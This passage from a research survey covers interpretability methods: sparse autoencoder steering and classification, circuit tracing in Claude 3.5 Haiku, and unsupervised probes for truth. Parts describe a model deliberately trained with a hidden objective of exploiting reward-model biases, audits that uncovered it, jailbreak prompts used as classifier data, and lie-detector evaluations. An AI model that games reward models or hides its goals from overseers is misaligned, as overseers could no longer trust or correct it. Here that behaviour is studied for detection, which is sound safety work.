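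Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the published descriptions with tags from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each tag, they looked for the latent whose activity on the posts matched it best. After dropping rare tags and latents with very low output scores, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum. Steering with these latents came close to LoRA's performance on several forums but did worse than prompting. Latents and prompts scored nearly the same on the rating for including the concept.

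When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the output-score filter, the results hardly worsened. So a latent that closely matches a human topic often influences whether the model writes about that topic, contrary to what one might expect from AxBench. Topic selection explains some of the difference, since they tested topics for which a good latent existed, while Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list.

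In this experiment, the autoencoder learned a dictionary of 131,000 directions without labels, but labels were then needed to identify which directions to use. The experiment therefore shows that the dictionary contains useful directions, but not that unlabelled learning can identify them.

Taking the highest-scoring matches may not be the best way to choose latents for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that latents whose directions resemble that of a labelled probe tend to steer about equally well. This fits with feature splitting, where a category is divided among several similar latents, so selecting only one would leave much of the category unchanged.

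### Classifying with latents

Steering with a latent requires the right direction and strength. Classification is less demanding, and researchers expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage at it when labels are scarce or unreliable. If a dictionary has already separated the activations into meaningful categories, a classifier that uses only a few of them should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

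*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers that used a sparse autoencoder's latents with classifiers that used the model's original activations. They were tested on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. The activations came from the last token of each text, mainly in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The autoencoder's classifier used the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The classifiers that used the original activations included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

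Trying many dictionaries and reporting the best result on the test data would favour the autoencoders, because one could do well by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore used separate validation data to choose among a set of methods, then measured whether adding the autoencoder's classifiers to the set improved results on the test data.

With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the person would choose an autoencoder for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance would fall slightly. The researchers then reduced the training data to as few as two examples and varied one class's share of the examples from 5 to 95 per cent. Adding the autoencoders did not improve the average in either case. When the researchers assigned random labels to up to half of the training examples, the validation data became unreliable too, so they compared an autoencoder directly with logistic regression.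 The autoencoder again showed no overall advantage.

They also trained classifiers on one kind of text and tested them on another, for example by translating the sentences or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally did better than the autoencoder on these eight tasks. For three of them, the researchers asked a language model to rank the latents by relevance and discarded the least relevant ones. This helped in two tasks. In one of these, the classifier had to detect the phrase "living room". A latent for living rooms existed, but the classifier had also relied on others, such as one for scientific equipment.

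*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about this research, reports that the autoencoders repeatedly looked promising at first, then lost their advantage once the researchers found a strong enough alternative.

### DeepMind's test on new kinds of data

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for a task that matters to developers, recognising when a user intends harm. They trained classifiers on activations from Gemma 2 9B as it processed harmful requests from one collection and harmless ones from another. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, phrases or role-play scenarios meant to get past a model's refusals. Other prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as a word count.

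The training set had 4,046 examples. For the final test, the researchers used 3,850 prompts from other collections, with jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were not in the training set. A classifier that had only learned to recognise the training jailbreaks would do badly on this test.

An ordinary linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and over 0.999 on the new kinds of data. No single latent in Google's original dictionaries separated even the training examples well. A classifier using about 20 latents did, but it was clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the dictionary further on conversations closed only about half of that gap.

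Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the dictionary's full reconstruction instead of a few latents. Its score was only 0.002 lower than that of a probe on the original activations on ordinary test data, but 0.048 lower on the new kinds of data. There, the original probe ranked at most one pair of prompts in a thousand in the wrong order, and the probe on the reconstruction about one in twenty. The dictionary had therefore dropped information that matters for recognising harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and neither the reconstruction error nor the ordinary test would have shown how much.

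The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought harmful intent would be a simple combination of a few concepts such as danger and violence. One explanation they offer for the failure is that the model does not represent harmful intent through a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would not have a small set of latents for it. Another is that the dictionary missed some of the relevant concepts or learned them badly. The loss in the reconstruction supports the second explanation but does not rule out the first.

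Sam Marks, who had worked on an audit of a model with a planted hidden objective, objected to treating the experiment as a test of sparse autoencoders. He expected that even a complete dictionary of clear concepts might not give classifiers that generalise much better than ordinary probes. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team answered that a gap this large still suggested a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the autoencoders are poor.

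A reader of the same discussion pointed out that the model might have a concept close to harmful intent but different from the one in the labels. The test would then penalise a dictionary for capturing the model's concept instead of the labelled one. The reader suggested predicting the model's own behaviour instead, such as whether it will refuse a request. This would be a better test of whether a dictionary has found the variables the network uses, although a latent could predict refusals without causing them.

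### Tracing an answer through the model

The strongest evidence that models use some of the categories found without labels comes from research on whole chains of latents. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced a method that replaces a model's feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, which learns without labels.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with a transcoder of 30 million latents. For a given prompt, they calculated how much each active latent contributes to other latents and to the next word. In the simplest case, a latent's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the overlap between the direction it writes and the weights the other reads through. For instance, an activation of 2 and an overlap of 0.3 give a contribution of 0.6. These contributions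 form a network called an attribution graph. The researchers removed its minor parts and manually grouped latents with related meanings.

The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". It did this partly by working out the state first. The graph showed latents for Dallas contributing to latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to favour "Austin". There was also a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model had partly memorised the answer.

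Once they had fixed the groups and their names, the researchers tested the graph on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas latents, the Texas latents became less active, but those for "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most specific test, they suppressed the Texas latents and activated the California latents they had found with a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

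This meets the standard for use much better than a steering test in which the model writes more about Texas. The edit replaced one intermediate value, and the output changed to the answer the rest of the calculation would give for the new value. That answer was still a capital. *ADAG* (2026) reports that other researchers have found a very similar two-step calculation in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model. It also presents an automatic method for grouping and describing the parts of a graph, work that Lindsey and colleagues had to do by hand.

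In another example, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Latents for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing "rabbit" led the model to write a line ending naturally in "habit". The same kind of edit had no effect at other positions in the line. So the latents on the line break marked a choice that the model had made in advance and then used. A probe for words already in the text would not have tested for that choice there. The researchers found latents for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

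These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The method takes attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. It also includes error terms for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce, which nobody can interpret.

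Some of the edits are not fully independent tests of the graph. To edit latents that write to several layers, the researchers hold earlier activations fixed, so part of the result inside the network has to match the graph. They therefore rely mostly on changes in the model's output. They also usually suppress a latent by setting it to a negative multiple of its normal value, which does more than remove it.

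### A planted goal

A model with a known hidden goal gives researchers a rare chance to check whether the method finds something that matters. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training. It catered to supposed quirks of these systems, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. It therefore suggested chocolate even where it didn't belong, for example when asked for the best ingredient for a soup.

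Latents for reward-model biases were active in every conversation between a user and the assistant, though the researchers had expected them only where the biases were relevant. Training appears to have tied the goal to the assistant character itself.

The soup example also shows why finding a relevant latent is not enough. In the attribution graph, the latents for reward-model biases contributed only weakly to "Chocolate". Ordinary recipe latents, such as those related to herbs, contributed more strongly, and training had apparently connected them directly to the word. Yet pushing the bias latents to negative values changed the answer to "vegetables". The steering result alone would suggest that the bias latents were the main cause, but the graph suggests that they were a minor cause that could outweigh the others when strongly edited.

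The audit Marks worked on tested whether investigators could find a planted objective. Sparse autoencoders seemed valuable there, but Marks later noted that semantic search, which finds texts by meaning, was a good alternative. He mainly concluded that understanding training data without looking inside the model is easier than he had realised. The audit is still evidence that sparse autoencoders can help someone find an unexpected goal, but it is weaker evidence that they were needed.

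### Finding new concepts and acting on known ones

These results suggest that a labelled method usually does better if researchers already know the concept and have examples of it. A dictionary could be more useful for finding concepts that no one has thought to label. The DeepMind researcher who answered Marks took roughly this view, and thought most of the good applications of sparse autoencoders were in discovery and generating hypotheses.

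In DeepMind's project, one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless collection contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions, so a classifier could have told them apart by punctuation. Smith and colleagues corrected the data before running their main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same shortcut.

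But methods for discovering categories need to be compared with strong alternatives, just as methods for classification do. Kantamneni and colleagues could find similar flaws in data with an ordinary probe, trained on labels for the intended category. They looked at the texts in a large general collection to which the probe responded most strongly, and these showed what else it was responding to. So a labelled method can also uncover an unlabelled category, provided that it is mixed up with a labelled one.

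The other half of the division also has exceptions. Jørgensen and Hansen used latents fairly successfully to act on known topics, and the Texas experiment worked by replacing one familiar category with another. Marks describes a case in between, where researchers know which concept they want to remove but have no data that separate it from others. For example, when profession and gender always coincide in the biographies, someone who can recognise the latents for gender could remove them without collecting new labels.

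Even in that example, the simpler method of deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well. Marks accepts that this makes the task a less impressive demonstration, but still thinks the argument holds for concepts that don't correspond to particular words. For example, deleting words would not separate "what the model believes" from "what the model expects a person to believe" if the two always coincide in the data.

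### Using the weights as well

Recorded activations show what a layer contains, but not what later layers do with it. In the earlier example of a layer with two sources, the dictionary has a latent for each, but the next layer uses only their sum. The next layer's weights for the two sources are (1, 1), so the weights show one variable where the dictionary has two.

Transcoders use some of this information, because they learn from a block's outputs as well as its inputs. Parameter decomposition tries to split the weights themselves into simpler parts that each do one job. In the example, the weights form a single part that computes the sum. Such a part is closer to a variable that the network uses, but someone would still have to work out what it means.

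Another approach is to train a model in which most weights are 0, so that each unit takes input from only a few others. Barez and colleagues count this weight-sparse training among the methods that aim to make a model interpretable by design. It avoids the need for a second learner, which would describe the first imperfectly. But it produces a new model, whose categories may differ from those an existing dense model has learned.

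### What researchers propose to do next

Those who want to improve dictionaries can point to faults with known causes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso blame the design and training of autoencoders, while Jørgensen and Hansen place more of the blame on how researchers label and select latents. Smith and colleagues still see value in improving dictionaries, and in 2025 they named Matryoshka autoencoders as an encouraging example. They want this work to focus on specific failures instead of small gains in reconstruction.

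Lindsey and colleagues call their present method a stepping stone and doubt that cross-layer transcoders are the best long-term way to describe a model. One reason to look for a different kind of description is that a dictionary cuts curved features, such as the character count, into many separate latents. The researchers still favour methods that don't require a hypothesis in advance, because they expect the mechanisms of more capable models to be harder to guess.

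Smith and colleagues at DeepMind, like Kantamneni and colleagues, want to judge sparse autoencoders by how well they perform on practical tasks. The DeepMind team argued that if sparse autoencoders were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods. They also doubted that a set of "true concepts" exists. Partly because of their results, the team cut back its fundamental research on autoencoders, though it kept them as one tool among others. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues call this approach pragmatic and contrast it with an ambitious one that aims to explain a model's mechanisms completely.

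Marks agrees that dictionaries are closer to a sophisticated form of clustering than to a list of the model's true directions, but he is less disappointed by this. He never thought interpretability had to be exhaustive to be useful, and he believes that if it is going to help at all, a vague and partial version should help already. He attributes only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the rest comes from overseeing a model's reasoning where no available data isolate the part that matters.

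## Finding truth without labels

Truth is a category that researchers would particularly like to find without labels, because people can label only the statements they can judge themselves. A language model trained to imitate text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to earn people's approval may make errors they don't notice. If the model still represents internally whether a statement is true, a method that reads this representation could check answers that people can't. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed such a method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a single direction rather than the thousands that a sparse autoencoder learns.

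### A question and both its answers

The method uses the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be right. Researchers write a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". They run both texts through the model and record the activation vector at the last token of each. One text is true and the other false, but the method has no label showing which is which.

The two vectors differ most obviously because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, the researchers subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and do the same for "No". Suppose a unit's activation is 4 for true texts ending in "Yes", 2 for false ones, −2 for true texts ending in "No" and −4 for false ones. If half the texts in each group are true, the averages are 3 and −3. After subtraction, the unit's activation is 1 for every true text and −1 for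 every false one.

A linear probe then turns each vector into a number between 0 and 1, with the same squashing function as the hidden units of 1988. Let p₊ be its output for the "Yes" text and p₋ its output for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe's weights to minimise the average over all questions of

loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is small if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small if at least one output is close to 0. Without the second term, a probe that always gave 0.5 would have zero loss.

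| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The probe answers a question by averaging p₊ and 1 − p₋. In the first row this gives 0.85, so the answer is "yes". The loss doesn't determine whether high outputs mean true or false, because a probe with every answer reversed can do equally well. Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and reported the better one. They also describe how statements joined by "and" could in principle show which reading is right without labels.

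Across five models and ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 per cent of the time. The models' own answers, adjusted so that half were "yes", were right 67.2 per cent of the time, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7 per cent. The models date from before 2023, and some answered direct questions little better than chance. One model, T5, accounts for more than half of CCS's average gain over the models' own answers.

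Burns and colleagues also ran a test closer to the method's purpose, in which they put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. The researchers note that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the drop may be due to the unusual prompt rather than to the model imitating errors it could detect.

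### Any property of the questions will do

Burns and colleagues argued that few other features in a language model would satisfy these consistency conditions. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that for every yes-or-no property of the questions, some probe has a loss of zero. This probe outputs p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 for questions with the property, and swaps the two values for the rest. The loss is zero because the two outputs always add up to 1 and one is always 0.

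Suppose that someone adds the word "Banana" to both texts for two questions, and "Shed" to both texts for two others:

| Question | Correct answer | Added word | Truth probe (p₊, p₋) | Word probe (p₊, p₋) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | Banana | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | Banana | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is ice colder than steam? | Yes | Shed | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is seven an even number? | No | Shed | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

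Both probes have zero loss on every question, but the word probe answers only two of the four correctly. All 16 possible sets of answers to the four yes-or-no questions have zero loss.

Probes that fall short of a perfect loss have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues made the confidence term symmetric, so that it rewards outputs near 1 as well as those near 0. With this change, replacing p₊ and p₋ by 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋ on any chosen questions leaves a probe's loss unchanged. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but keeps the loss at 0.02.

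These proofs don't show that training will find the wrong probe. The word probe can't just detect "Banana", because that word appears in both texts of a pair and the probe would output 1 for both. It has to output 1 for texts that combine "Yes" with "Banana" or "No" with "Shed", and a linear probe can do this only if the activations already contain that combination as a direction. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice.

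Researchers tested unlabelled methods on film reviews using Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each text ended by calling the review positive or negative, and with ordinary prompts the methods were good at identifying the correct description. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each text, accuracy fell to 50 per cent. K-means and principal component analysis separated the texts by the added word instead. Many of the contrast-consistent search (CCS) probes, which differed only in their random seed, also did this perfectly.

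In a more natural version, the prompt said that an expert named Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion chosen at random. The methods then predicted Alice's opinion rather than the review's tone. With T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, they did so only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times. In another experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the text being classified, but earlier examples showed her refusing to classify anything as a company because she disliked capitalism. On texts about companies, nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while the other methods mostly stayed correct.

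Farquhar and colleagues caution that, in the film reviews, a probe could score well on Alice's opinion by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" at the end matched the one she had used. The probe need not have found a representation of what Alice thinks.

### The most prominent contrast

Burns and colleagues found that the first principal component of the differences between "Yes" and "No" vectors gave the right answer 70.1 per cent of the time, almost as often as CCS. This method uses only variance and does not use consistency.

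Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain why the two agree so closely in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*. On five sets of statements and reviews, CCS was right 87 to 100 per cent of the time in Llama 2 7B. It was right 81 to 100 per cent of the time with only the confidence term, but only 60 to 70 per cent with only the consistency term. The confidence term rewards outputs close to 0 or 1, which require a large total. The easiest way to get a large total is to follow a direction in which the activations vary a lot, so the term pulls CCS towards whatever is most prominent in them.

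The consistency term has the opposite weakness. Totals of 3 and −2.8 for the two texts show a clear contrast, but they add up to 0.2 instead of zero. Totals of 0.05 and 0.05 show no contrast, yet they add up to only 0.1. Schouten and Bloem argue that this error should be small relative to the size of the totals, which favours the first pair. Their version has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on a random seed, and it is about as accurate as CCS. It also indicates how many strongly contrasting directions the data contain. In the datasets where CCS was unreliable, the pairs of texts did not isolate just one such direction. This count can warn of unreliable results, but a single strong contrast could still reflect Alice's opinion rather than the truth.

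If researchers know what the distractor is, they may be able to remove it. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting the activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately. In the four-question example, the "Banana" questions would form one cluster and the "Shed" questions another. Within a cluster, the word probe gives every "Yes" text the same output, so subtracting the cluster's average removes the word probe's signal. The signal that separates true texts from false ones remains because each cluster contains one question with the answer "yes" and one with "no".

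Changing the prompt can also help. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, Chinchilla's activations gave better results when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid myths. Farquhar and colleagues object that the theory gives no way to tell which prompt is right. Researchers could pick the best one only by checking prompts against known answers, which they wouldn't have in the cases that matter.

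### Answers that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a whole set of answers that the model finds mutually predictable. Their method uses the model's predictions of the next token, not its internal activations. It hides one label at a time, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the probability the model gives to the hidden label:

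score = α × Σ log P(label i | example i and all other labelled examples) − number of logical contradictions

The constant α sets the balance between the two parts. If the model gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the sum of natural logarithms is −0.42, compared with −2.04 at 0.6 each. The second part stops the method from labelling everything true, which would make every label easy to predict.

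Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Exactly one claim in each opposing pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Two of these sets favour good behaviour in one pair and bad behaviour in the other, so their labels predict each other badly. Of the other two, the model assigns a higher probability to the set that favours honesty and correct code, because it has learned how people use the word "harmless". The wording of the claims therefore helps to determine which answers mean true, which the CCS loss leaves open.

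The search starts with about eight random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label the model considers most likely, repairs any contradictions and usually keeps the change only if the score improves. The researchers then train the model on the finished labels. On TruthfulQA, the questions about misconceptions, accuracy was 90.9 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent after training on the correct labels and 63.0 per cent for CCS.

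In one task, the model was given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and had to identify the man's. Five human annotators were right about 60 per cent of the time, while the unlabelled method and training on the correct labels both reached about 80 per cent. So the method isn't limited to human accuracy. But where people are close to guessing, they may not share a strong error that the model could pick up, so a widespread false belief would be a harder test.

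Wen and colleagues also tested the method on a task in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no reason to connect mentioning the sun with quality, and the method, as it should, did no better than guessing. Like CCS, the method finds a distinction that is already prominent in the model.

Later work makes the high scores less impressive. In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed the model a few examples with random labels, which closed 53 to 93 per cent of the gap in performance between giving it no examples and giving it many correctly labelled ones. Feeding the model's predictions back as new examples, while removing contradictions, closed 83 to 100 per cent of the gap. Most of the improvement on these datasets therefore doesn't require the full search for mutually predictable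 labels.

They also found that the contradiction check for TruthfulQA used the correct labels. It required two answers to the same question to share a label if both were correct or both were incorrect. If the model recognises one wrong answer, the check can determine the labels of the others, including those the model is unsure about. The check doesn't fully explain the method's performance, since Wen and colleagues report only moderately worse results without it. However, Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce the method's results on two other datasets with the original code and settings. On one, label accuracy rose to about 75 per cent and then fell to about 46 per cent.

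### When something is more salient than truth

All these datasets favoured unlabelled methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) made harder datasets and tested CCS, principal components, repeated prompting and several combinations on them. They also tested probes trained with labels on an easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, hoping the probes would also work on the harder datasets.

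In the first test, Llama 3.1 8B had to choose the better of two solutions to a maths problem. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points for most methods when one solution, chosen at random, was described in the prompt as having a professor's answer. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. The loss seems to depend on how prominent the distractor is to the model. Normalising by clusters did not noticeably reduce the effect of mentioning the professor.

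The researchers also tested the methods on statements by politicians and other public figures. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements better by political leaning than by correctness. A model of this size may lack the information needed to judge many of the statements, which would make political leaning even easier to find. The result is still a problem, because a user without labels would receive confident answers about political leaning instead of correctness.

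Normalisation can fail when the data are unbalanced. If the correct answer to every question is "yes", every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false along with the difference between the words. As expected, CCS did worse after training only on correct maths solutions. But it did as well or better after training only on incorrect ones, which the same reasoning doesn't predict.

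Detecting malicious computer commands is a realistic case because nearly all available examples would be safe. When 99 or 100 per cent of the examples were safe, no unlabelled method had more than a 75 per cent chance of ranking a safe sequence of commands above a malicious one. The probe trained on comparing numbers reached 87 per cent with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but only 67 per cent with the smaller model.

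The third difficulty was questions without a correct answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements. A good method should score the value judgements near the middle, but the unlabelled methods were about as confident on them as on the maths. Combining many directions, or adding labels from the easy task, helped in some tests but not reliably.

### What is true and what people would say

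The professor and Alice appear in the prompt, so a researcher can remove them or check for their influence. But a person's expected opinion may be prominent even when the prompt mentions nobody. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, which often requires predicting what the writers believed. Farquhar and colleagues expect models to represent the beliefs of many groups, including political parties and followers of various superstitions.

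Suppose a model represents both whether a statement is true and whether a typical person would call it true, and that the typical person answers 950 of 1,000 test questions correctly. A probe for either representation would satisfy the CCS loss perfectly, because a person who answers "yes" to a question also rejects "no". Against the correct answers, the truth probe scores 100 per cent and the opinion probe 95. If the labels come from typical people, the scores are reversed. If the test includes only questions that people get right, both probes score 100 per cent, even though they would disagree on the questions people get wrong, which are the ones the method is wanted for.

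Additional logical conditions would exclude some of the alternatives. For example, three people might each hold consistent views on two claims, A and B. The first accepts both, the second only A and the third only B. Most of them accept A and most accept B, but most reject "A and B". A rule about "and" would therefore exclude a probe for the majority view in this case. It wouldn't exclude a probe for any one person's beliefs, because each person is consistent, and logical conditions can't distinguish consistent but mistaken beliefs from correct ones.

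Mutual predictability faces the same difficulty. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes methods of this kind as choosing the answers that are jointly most likely according to the pretrained model. If much of the training text repeats the same false belief, answers that follow it could be jointly more likely than the correct ones. The prompt does little to prevent this, since it ends "I think this claim is" without specifying who is speaking. The method's high scores on TruthfulQA show that it doesn't always follow popular misconceptions. But people have written a good deal about why those misconceptions are wrong, and they can't have done this for errors nobody has discovered.

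Labels let researchers separate at least some beliefs from truth. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compared false statements that people of a past era believed with false statements they did not. The direction separating the two groups was almost at right angles to the direction of a probe that separates true from false statements. The model therefore seems to represent whether people then believed a statement separately from whether it is true. According to the paper, the truth probe may itself track how likely or coherent a statement sounds.

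Testing whether a probe has found the model's own view requires independent evidence of that view. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the answers the model gives consistently, over five attempts at each question, as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. It then has the model play a character who contradicts those answers and checks whether probes still recover the originals. The test drops every question the assistant answers incorrectly, so it can distinguish the model's view from the character's but not from the truth.

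It also assumes that the model's view stays the same while it plays the character. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) questions this kind of assumption. The researchers prompted Google's Gemini to act as Qwen, another company's model, and had so much trouble getting it to drop the role that they thought the prompt had changed its belief about its own identity. If so, a probe that classified "I am Qwen" as true would be reading the model's belief correctly, even though the statement is false.

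A model's later behaviour can provide evidence that doesn't depend on what it says about the statement itself. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025), researchers trained probes on labelled true and false statements and applied them to models' own answers. The probes' outputs sometimes differed from the correct answers, but they helped to predict whether a model would retract its answer. We would not expect a probe that tracked only truth to predict retraction in cases where the model was confidently wrong.
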